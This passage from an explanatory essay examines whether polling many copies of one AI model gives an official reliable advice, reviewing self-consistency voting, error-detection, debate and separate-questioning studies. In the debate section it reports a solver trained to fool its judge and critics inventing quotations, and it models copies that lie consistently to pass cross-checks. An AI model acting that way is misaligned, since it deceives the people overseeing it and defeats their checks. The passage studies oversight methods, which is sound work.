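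The results were in the same direction in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without, on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. Most participants corrected either almost fully or hardly at all, and those with higher school grades and reasoning scores corrected more. Failing to correct for the overlap reduced the group's average earnings by about €2.70, almost half of what participants earned for accuracy. Tripling the rewards made people take longer but didn't improve their estimates.

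Participants mostly had trouble noticing the problem. With only two computers and one averaged message, they no longer made the mistake, although in that version the averaged message was itself the right answer. When Enke and Zimmermann added more messages based on the same two computers, the mistake returned, even though the correct calculation was no harder. The mistake shrank when participants switched between overlapping and separate messages from task to task, which drew attention to the difference.

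An official who polls a hundred copies is in a worse position than these participants. The official gets far more messages, and none of them shows the shared part separately, so even an official who notices the overlap can't subtract it.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied a simpler kind of repetition. They showed 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Every participant read one pessimistic article. One group also read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, a second group read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one. Compared with the third group, four different experts raised confidence by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant.

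Participants could pick out the experts they had read about from a list, so the result wasn't due to people overlooking the repeated name. Excluding those who did badly on this recognition task made the effect of repetition slightly larger. Repetition also raised confidence when the extra articles added no new facts. In a second experiment, student essays on a Swedish tax proposal all presented the same six facts, and four essays citing one source still raised confidence by 11 points, compared with 12 for four sources.

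In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of agreement they would find more believable. Half chose agreement among different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred a single source. Those who chose different sources still gained 14 points of confidence from a repeated source, compared with 20 from separate ones. That difference wasn't significant either, but with only about 80 people in the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate discount for the repeated source.

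People did discount repetition when the question was whether a bear had been seen at a school. Four articles citing four different students raised their confidence by 23 points, while four citing the same student raised it by only 4. People seem to find it much easier to discount repeated reports of one person's sighting than repeated reports of one economic forecast, and advice on a flood-defence budget is more like the forecast.

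The participants' reasoning is partly defensible. Yousif and colleagues point out that readers might assume journalists check an expert before citing them, which would make four citations of the same expert a sign of quality. Even the students might have chosen the most persuasive source. Copies of an AI model provide no such endorsement, because none of them chose the model after comparing it with others.

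Later experiments suggest a different explanation, that people undervalue independent agreement as well as overvaluing repetition. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes how Connor Desai and colleagues reproduced the illusion with articles about a fictional tax policy. They then asked whether people treat repetition of one source like agreement among several because they assume that different experts share data or methods anyway. When the experimenters strongly emphasised that the sources were independent, people found separate sources more persuasive. But this doesn't explain why repeating one source should raise confidence by 11 points when the essays contain no new facts.

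Even when people distinguish between several experts and one, the effect on their confidence can be small. Alister and colleagues (2025) showed participants mock social media posts in which either several experts or only one supported a claim. On average, participants were slightly more confident in a claim when several experts supported it, but only 23% consistently preferred independent agreement.

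These experiments used people or simple computers as sources, so they are only indirect evidence of how an official would react to a hundred matching answers from an AI model. Telling the official that all the answers came from one model might help, since drawing attention to the overlap helped in Bonn. But a label alone may not be enough, since it wasn't enough for the readers of the articles about Japan, who saw the expert's name in blue underlined text every time.

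## What happens in practice when the same AI model is asked many times?

How useful a majority vote among copies is depends on whether the copies tend to give the same wrong answer. Researchers have measured this by asking one AI model the same questions many times, using questions with known answers. The models in these experiments had nothing to gain from any particular answer, so the results concern mistakes, not the effects of incentives.

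### Voting across chains of reasoning

Polling became a standard way to use language models after 2022. Models of that time did better on reasoning problems if they wrote out their steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They usually generated one such chain by always choosing the most probable next token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 chains at random, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency.

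Asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A version of GPT-3 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. Gains on commonsense questions were smaller, between 1.7 and 6.3 points for PaLM on two of the tests.

Wang and colleagues suggested that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones go wrong in different ways. Suppose the official asks how many sandbags a 240-metre wall needs, at five per metre in each of three layers. One copy works out 1,200 per layer and multiplies by three. Another works out 15 per metre and multiplies by 240. Both get 3,600. Copies that slip in the multiplication will give scattered answers, such as 3,400 or 4,200, that get few votes each. But if the wording makes the three layers easy to overlook, most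 copies will overlook them, and the most common answer will be 1,200.

Voting works only where software can tell that two answers are the same, as with a number or a multiple-choice letter. It also helps only when the answers differ, and leading models' answers now rarely do. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples for each of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95% of the questions. When they were wrong, they were typically wrong all five times. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answers wrong. Small models were unanimous on only 35 to 45% of questions and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points from voting, though for one of them voting made 58 correct answers wrong while correcting 98 others.

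### When the wrong answer wins

On harder questions, voting can make a model less likely to answer correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

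These results are compatible because a large vote pushes the chance of being right on each question towards 0% or 100%. Suppose copies are right 15% of the time on three questions that each have one popular wrong answer, and 45% of the time on a fourth question where the wrong answers are spread across many options. A large vote gets the first three wrong and the fourth right. Accuracy falls on three of the four questions, but average accuracy rises from 22.5% to 25%.

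An official who cares about the average should still use majority voting in that case, but the gain isn't dependable. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm the result, Qwen's average accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. More votes don't always help, either. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which the majority answer's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, as in the embankment example.

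Copies of one model can agree strongly on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed coursework by 53 graduate students, who each put a share of the questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models 50 times, using their own prompts. On GPQA Diamond, the full gpt-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

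Sampling noise can't explain most of this, because the model tended to get the same questions wrong for different students. On 28% of the questions, every student who tried them with gpt-4.1 found at least 80% agreement and no more than 30% correct answers. On several questions, every student got the same wrong answer all 50 times, across more than one model or prompting condition. However, usually only two or three students tried each of these questions, and a few of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key.

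The smaller gpt-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers than the full model but was right slightly more often, 52% of the time against 48%. In a small follow-up with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often, 36% of the time against 20%. The exact error rates will not carry over to newer models, but the comparisons show that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

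In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, the majority answer was still more likely to be right when more copies agreed, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The link was stronger on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the four-option science questions. This fits the explanation by Wang and colleagues, because copies that err independently are less likely to give the same wrong answer when there are a thousand possible answers.

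### Where the clustering comes from

Copies might agree on a wrong answer just because the model tends to choose it on that question. If a model picks a wrong option 80% of the time, 50 independent draws will give it about 40 votes. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this tendency is enough to explain the agreement. They estimated gpt-4.1's tendency on each question from some of the runs Ding had collected, simulated independent draws with that tendency, and compared the result with a run they had left out.

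The simulated draws reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement in wrong majorities on the science questions and 59 to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, which Zhang and colleagues ran themselves under one fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The shortfall on AIME may come from the students' different prompts, because it disappeared when the simulation let the leaning vary from run to run. So copies with the same prompt behave much like repeated throws of one loaded die, with a different loading for each question.

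Some of the bias that copies share has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Ding presented the options for 48 science questions in three different orders. The majority of gpt-4.1's answers chose the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for gpt-4.1-mini. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. A hundred copies that see the options in the same order will share this preference, and someone counting their answers can mistake it for agreement about science.

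Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that written-out reasoning makes wrong answers cluster more, even though it gives copies more chances to diverge. Althoubi took eight samples per problem on five tests from two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning the user can switch on or off without changing the weights. For both sizes on all five tests, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, the chance rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. The increase persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

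Reasoning also made the model right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%, leaving fewer problems where clustered wrong answers could outvote the correct one. Across the eight models in the study, voting on the mathematics set raised accuracy by 1.1 points for those that reasoned and 3.5 points for the others. In both groups, this cut the error rate by about a quarter.

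Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident copies, on eight models and five tests, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. When a copy of Qwen disagreed with the majority, the letter it chose was typically about 700 million times more probable than the next-best letter at the moment of answering, because the reasoning it had already written had nearly determined the answer. Copies that agreed with the majority were also nearly certain, so confidence didn't distinguish the two groups.

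### Yes-or-no questions

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the most negative results. They asked five open-weight models each yes-or-no question 25 times at a given temperature, then compared the average accuracy of single answers with the accuracy of the majority answer. The table shows accuracy before and after voting for three of their tests: factual questions, expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and forecasts of events later than the models' training data.

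| Model | Facts | Expert questions | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 27.3% → 28.7% | 52.6% → 53.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% → 79.9% | 10.1% → 11.7% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% → 80.0% | 11.7% → 8.7% | 49.3% → 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% | 49.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 21.4% → 20.2% | 51.8% → 52.1% |

Asking for 25 answers instead of one brought no consistent gain. But the experiment used only 100 factual questions, 100 forecasts and 35 expert questions, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The expert questions are also an unusual sample, because they come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators chose questions that leading models of the time got wrong.

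On a fourth test, of common sense, three of four models appear to lose more than 20 points by voting, but those figures look doubtful. Voting can lower a score that much only if many of the questions the majority gets wrong are close calls, and close calls should often flip when the sampling changes. Yet the majority answer changed in only 1.5% of cases on this test when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0.

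Yes-or-no questions are arguably the least favourable setting for self-consistency, because every mistake gives the same wrong answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for polling. Their paper also credits automatic checkers for the success of repeated sampling in mathematics, but Wang and colleagues gained 18 points without a checker. The negative result is therefore best read as applying to short factual answers, where a model either has the knowledge or doesn't.

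*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the same kinds of test and conclusion. It is probably the same study under a new title, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### Averaging numerical estimates

The most favourable recent results concern quantities. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) tests whether averaging improves a model's estimates, using 960 prompts entered by hand. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each estimated eight quantities 30 times, and another 240 prompts went into a pool of all three models. Five of the quantities required rough reasoning, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. The other three were a company's later share price or subscriber count, which the models projected from anonymised past figures.

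For each model taken alone, averaging reduced the error in 23 of 24 cases. A high count is unsurprising, because the error of an average can never exceed the average error of the estimates. If one estimate is 10 too high and another is 4 too low, they miss by 7 on average, but their mean is only 3 too high. If both are too high, by 10 and by 4, their mean is 7 too high, which is no better than their average error. The size of the reduction matters more than the count, and it depends on whether the estimates lie on both sides of the truth.

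| Model and quantity | Typical error of one estimate | Error of the average of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, units of blood donated per day | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, average world income | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5, petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 42.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 88.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost of rebuilding the subway | 421% | 403% |
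| Claude Sonnet 4.5, online retailer's share price | 22.6% | 22.6% |

In the median case, averaging removed a little under a fifth of the error. It removed more than half in six cases and less than a tenth in nine. (The fall of 37 percentage points that Brenne and Meske highlight comes from the pool of three models.)

The last row of the table clearly shows a shared error in a numerical estimate. Claude's 30 estimates of the share price averaged $143, with a standard deviation of $6.61. If the estimates were independent and unbiased, the standard error of their average would be about $1.20. The true price was $184.63, about 35 standard errors above the average.

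The models also gave a range with each estimate, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Between 23% and 100% of the ranges contained it, depending on the model and the task. Estimates with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 for single models. Some of that correlation may only reflect differences in difficulty among the eight tasks.

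### Disagreement as a warning sign

If copies disagree on a question with a single right answer, the official knows that some of them are wrong. When the most common answer gets 60% of the votes, for example, at least 40% of the copies are wrong, whatever the right answer is. If the copies all agree, the official can't tell from the votes whether any are wrong.

When copies answer in sentences, a program first has to decide which of them disagree. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

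−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose the official asks ten copies why an embankment leaks. If all ten blame burrowing animals, even in different words, the entropy is 0. If seven blame animals, two blame a cracked pipe and one blames poor clay, it is 0.80. If all ten give different explanations, it is 2.30, and the official would know to send an engineer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well comparing repeated answers catches errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 extra samples meant the same as the model's wrong answer. Their score was the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

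The second figure follows almost directly from the definition, since a self-consistent error produces no disagreement to detect. Other methods struggled too, which is more informative. The score of a detector trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Tan and colleagues also compared nine models of different sizes from two families. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If that trend holds, checking for disagreement will catch a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve.

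Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in current models in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then took three more answers to each question. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong at first, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Claude got eight wrong, and the same happened on two. On the scale that Tan and colleagues used, agreement scored 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude. Asking each model to state its confidence along with its first answer scored 0.96 and 0.94.

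These scores are rough because they rest on so few errors, and stated confidence doesn't always do this well. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that it rose faster than accuracy and often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the request for confidence, without changing its meaning, moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9% of answers.

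Disagreement is more useful for deciding where to spend effort. On Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged needed an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. But convergence didn't make an answer safe to accept. In Bahuguna's experiment, an official would be most inclined to leave the questions with the highest agreement unchecked, yet Qwen's majority answer was right on 52.5% of them and Llama's on 28.6%. Llama was more accurate on the questions with the least agreement.

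Asking a model repeatedly can also reveal mistakes that a high score on single tries doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

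All five models could solve every family at least some of the time, so many of their failures were lapses, and a majority vote can correct occasional lapses. But a model may fail one variant every time while solving the other three, and asking more copies that variant wouldn't help. Kelly and colleagues didn't test voting. They also kept a starting question only if at least one model failed it at least once in four tries, so their test overstates how often leading models slip on easy questions in general.

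### Four kinds of question

When software or an engineer can check the reasoning, the official doesn't need a majority, because one correct copy among a hundred is enough. Without a checker, polling helps if the copies that are wrong give different answers, but even in mathematics they often give the same one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. On the problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up between 65% and 87% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems, the share was between 20% and 63%.

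Averaging nearly always improves numerical estimates, but it is hard to predict by how much. Brenne and Meske's figures don't clearly support their suggestion that averaging works best for quantities with a historical trend. Averaging removed 90% of Gemini's error in projecting subscriber numbers but only 1% of its error in projecting the retailer's share price. The model's past estimates of similar quantities would be a better guide to how much averaging will help, because they show whether its errors fall on both sides of the truth.

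Asking a model the same factual question many times mostly shows whether it has a settled answer. If copies disagree about when a sluice gate was last replaced, the official knows to look it up. Even when they agree, the answer may be wrong, and asking again will rarely reveal the mistake, so important facts still need to be looked up.

Contested judgements, such as whether to protect the old town before the farmland, have no agreed answer to score against, so these experiments can't show whether polling copies improves them. Copies may well agree on a verdict, as they often did on the open questions that Ballestero and colleagues asked, but that agreement may not hold under a different prompt. The official could learn more about how firm the verdict is by changing the wording, the order of the options and the named recipient of the advice than by repeating the same question.

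## Can copies be questioned so that they check one another?

Advisers with different biases kept each other honest because they wanted different things and neither controlled the other's report. Copies that answer the same question lack both conditions. The official can try to create these conditions by telling copies to argue opposite sides, questioning them separately or dividing the documents among them. The official can also ask for evidence to look up instead of relying on the copies' word.

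### Arguing opposite sides

The official could tell one copy to argue for more spending on flood defences and another to argue for less, but these instructions may not give the copies different interests. The treasury analyst was useful because he objected only when objecting benefited him, so his agreement was evidence that the model's figure was right. A copy told to argue for less will do so whether the right share is 0.30 or 0.70. Its objection is therefore not evidence of the right share, and the official has to judge its arguments.

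Rewarding copies for winning gives them opposing interests, provided the reward influences them more than any bias they share. If a judge's verdict gives one copy a reward of r and the other 1 − r, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. No joint change in strategy can then benefit both, and even a single policy playing both roles can't raise its total reward.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a contest of this kind, called debate, in 2018. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as two powerful AI systems arguing about whether an AI output is correct, with a human judging the outcome. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. A known difficulty is that a debater may make an argument so tangled that the judge can't find its flaw.

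*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews early experiments with debate, which gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see, though much of the benefit may have come from debaters supplying evidence from the passage. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem.

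In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues had one copy of a model solve a programming or logic problem and another copy critique the solution, either agreeing or disagreeing with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence, and made no difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests a use for copies beyond polling them. Checking a solution is a different task from producing one, so a copy may catch a mistake that it would have made itself.

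Nobody rewarded those critics for winning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known technologies, again without rewarding either for winning. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The starting figures were low partly because the experimenters had chosen participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall could be due to chance.

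Assigning copies to opposite sides of a debate doesn't remove a belief they share. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held. That helps the judge when the belief is true. But if every copy has learned the same false rule about clay embankments, the copy assigned to argue for the truth will probably make the weaker case.

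### Training copies to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) changed the rewards. They trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic.

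The solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop this trick, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

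Rewards also overrode instructions. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions. They often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lowered their reward. In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, but training taught it to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. In preliminary trials, critics that did not train alongside the solver brought no benefit.

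But opposing rewards don't make the critic honest, because it is rewarded for winning whether or not it is right. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of criticisms, the critic won almost every time because long criticisms swayed the judge. They think critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. An official who uses a finished model also can't retrain it and can only give it instructions.

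Debate may also not be worth the extra computation. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In one arrangement, GPT-4o picked the best draft. In another, AI agents defended the drafts in a structured debate before GPT-4o chose. The simple method won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%, although the debate used about 2.5 times as much text. But GPT-4o also scored the contest, and this favoured the method that relied most directly on its preferences. The panel also consisted of different models, and nobody had trained them to debate. The result is therefore a reason to compare debate with a simple choice among drafts, but it is weak evidence about copies with opposing rewards.

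### Questioning copies separately

Suspects who can't confer find it hard to keep an invented story consistent. The official can likewise question each copy about details in a separate conversation, so that no copy can adjust its answers to match another's.

Suppose the right share is 0.50 and two copies both report 0.583. The official asks each copy which of twelve stretches of embankment needs the extra money. If the copies had a real reason for the higher share, they will take the answer from the survey and agree. If each invents an answer by picking a stretch at random, they will agree only one time in twelve. With three such questions, they will agree on all three one time in 1,728.

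Copies of one model don't invent details as independently as that. Two copies would agree on all three invented details 37% of the time, and two people 3% of the time, if each detail matched as often as answers did when Ballestero and colleagues rewarded agreement, and if the matches were independent of one another. Agreement on details is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty from copies than from people.

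Agreement between copies is no evidence against a lie that every copy would tell in the same way. Suppose the model's policy is to add a sixth to every repair cost in a survey. Two copies that read the survey will name the same stretch for repair, cite the same page and give the same false cost. Asking more questions will only produce more agreement, because both copies derive the lie from the same inputs.

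The official can also check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose the right shares are 0.30 for flood walls and 0.20 for pumps, or 0.50 in total. The official asks one copy about walls, another about pumps and a third about the total. If each adds 1/12 to its answer, they report 0.383, 0.283 and 0.583. The two parts add up to 0.667, which exceeds the reported total by 1/12, so the official can find the bias without knowing any of the right shares.

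But if the copies instead overstate every cost by a sixth, they report 0.35, 0.233 and 0.583. The parts add up to the total, even though the total is as wrong as before. A model trained against such checks could learn to distort its answers in this consistent way.

Related questions can still show how well a model's answer will hold up against misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 factual questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as peers who agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then measured how well models answered questions about related facts. In a test with a misleading peer, Qwen's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the questions where it had done best on the related facts and by 28.8% where it had done worst.

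The method has two limits for the official's purpose. Xu and colleagues needed the correct answers to the related questions to calculate their score. They also tested only answers that were already correct, so the results can't show that a consistent set of answers is true.

Separate questioning works better if the second copy lacks the first one's reason to lie. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had five AI models write statements about 1,000 films, labelled as true or false. When the models later judged the same statements without the labels and gave a definite answer, they agreed with their own earlier labels 92 to 99% of the time. So if one copy lies because it was instructed to, a copy without that instruction will usually catch the lie. If the contractor's prompt creates the bias towards spending, the official can ask a copy outside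 the contractor's software, but if the bias is in the weights, that copy will have it too.

The questions also have to be neutral. When Dutta and colleagues asked "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?", GPT-5 confirmed that there was such a scene in 46% of the films and Claude Opus 4 in 8%. About 12% of the films actually had one. After a second push, GPT-5 confirmed the scene in 68%. Similarly, if an official asks several copies why the pumps cost so much, the copies may give matching explanations even if the cost isn't high.

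### Dividing the documents

If each copy reads something different, they can't all work from the same distorted survey. But the same bias still affects what each one decides to report.

Suppose the archive holds many short inspection reports. Each contains either "spend more" or "spend less", and the chance that it contains "spend more" equals the right share, x. The official gives one report to each of n copies and asks which phrase it contains. If all the copies are honest and k of them answer "spend more", the official's best estimate of x is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

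One false "more" raises that estimate by 1/(n + 2). For a copy with a bias of 1/12, the best decision is 1/12 higher, so the copy gains from any rise smaller than 1/6 and loses from any larger one. With four copies, a lie raises the decision by exactly 1/6, so no copy gains by lying, but with five the rise is only 1/7, so a copy does gain.

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) shows that when a policymaker polls citizens who each have some private information, everyone can be honest in a small poll but not in a large one. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) explains that in a small poll, one false answer can push the policy further than the liar wants. In a large poll, each answer moves the policy only slightly, so lying doesn't carry that risk.

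The four copies also gain nothing by lying together, even if they share a policy. Any combination of lies either leaves the decision unchanged or moves it by at least 1/6, which is too far to benefit them.

Unfortunately, the official gets this honesty by using very little evidence. With four honest answers, the expected loss is 1/36, about 0.028, which is no better than consulting one copy that knows x exactly and reveals only whether x is above 1/3. A single copy that had read all four reports would also have no reason to misstate the count, because changing it by one would still move the decision by 1/6, so dividing the documents among the copies is not what keeps them honest.

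Morgan and Stocken found that large polls can still reveal everything if enough people lean each way and some have views close to the policymaker's. People with close views, the centrists, answer honestly, while people with stronger leanings exaggerate. As the poll grows, centrists make up a smaller share of it, but their number rises without limit. If the policymaker's views are too far from everyone else's, even a very large poll can't reveal everything. An official who polls copies that all want to spend 1/12 too much is in that position, because none of the copies are centrists.

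A yes-or-no decision can go even worse. Suppose a flood barrier has a 50% chance of being worthwhile, and nine copies each read a different report that is right 70% of the time. The official will build the barrier if at least five copies say their report is favourable. The copies want it built if there is at least a 20% chance that it is worthwhile.

When a copy has an unfavourable report and the others are honest, its answer affects the decision only if the others split four to four. Their reports then cancel out, and the copy's own report leaves a 30% chance that the barrier is worthwhile. That is high enough for the copy to want it built, so it says "favourable". Every copy with an unfavourable report has the same reason to lie. If the copies wanted the barrier only when the chance was above 40%, they would all be honest.

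Levit and Malenko (2010), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, reached a similar conclusion about votes that company managers can ignore. These votes convey nothing about what shareholders know or want unless managers and shareholders have closely aligned interests, whereas binding votes always convey something. In the barrier example, the official could commit to building if at least four copies say "favourable". The answer of a copy with an unfavourable report would then change the decision only when exactly six of the nine reports were unfavourable. The chance that the barrier was worthwhile would be 7% in that case, so the copy would report honestly. But the official would also have to build when only four of the nine reports were favourable, and the chance would then be 30%.

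Dividing the documents among the copies does more to prevent honest mistakes. If one of ten surveys relies on an outdated flood map, ten copies that read all the surveys may all be misled. If each copy reads a different survey, only one is exposed to the error. But then no copy can notice where two surveys contradict each other, and all ten may still misread their surveys in the same way.

### Evidence the official can look up

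So far the official has had to trust the copies' reports of what they read. Now suppose each copy must cite a page in the archive to support its advice, and the official reads that page. A copy then can't make up a supporting page, though it can still leave out pages that count against its advice.

With evidence of this kind, a second adviser can help even if it has the same bias as the first. Suppose again that the barrier is as likely to be needed as not. If it is needed, the archive contains proof, and a copy has an 80% chance of finding it. If the barrier isn't needed, a copy may find proof of that, but a copy biased toward building it will hide the proof. The official therefore hears either proof that the barrier is needed or nothing.

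When one copy produces nothing, the chance that the barrier is needed falls from 50% to 17%. If a second copy searches independently and also produces nothing, the chance falls to 4%. The second copy is no more willing to share bad news than the first, but it has an incentive to share good news that the first one missed, so its silence is further evidence that the barrier isn't needed. A shared policy does no harm here because the copies can't gain by hiding good news together.

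The gain disappears if the copies find the same pages. The table shows what happens if the second search sometimes repeats the result of the first.

| How often the second search repeats the first | Chance that the barrier is needed if neither copy finds proof |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| Half the time | 11% |
| Nine times in ten | 16% |
| Always | 17% |

Copies with the same prompt and search tool will probably open many of the same pages. The official can make their searches more independent by giving each copy a different part of the archive or different search terms.

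*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisers who can hide evidence but not fake it, and who each have independent evidence. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each adviser shows exactly what it would show if it were alone, so a second adviser contributes only its own evidence.

When advisers are penalised for hiding evidence, each one reveals more if there is a second adviser. An adviser who hides unfavourable evidence expects the other's evidence to move the decision maker back towards the truth, so hiding it achieves less but still risks the penalty. If hiding evidence carries no penalty but showing it takes effort or money, a second adviser makes the first one show less. The decision maker can then be worse off with two advisers than with one, even if their biases are opposed. For copies of an AI model, training could penalise hiding evidence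 by lowering the reward whenever a later check uncovered an omission.

These checks work only if someone opens the cited pages. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to make up quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, judges in the two pairings where critics didn't help checked far less once a critic had spoken. The official can do part of this checking with ordinary software that searches the archive for each quoted sentence.

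### When copies see one another's answers

Copies that have read different documents might combine what they know by talking. But the theory gives little reason to expect biased copies to correct each other this way, since an adviser who hears another with the same bias will go along with the other's exaggeration. Experiments on honest mistakes aren't encouraging either.

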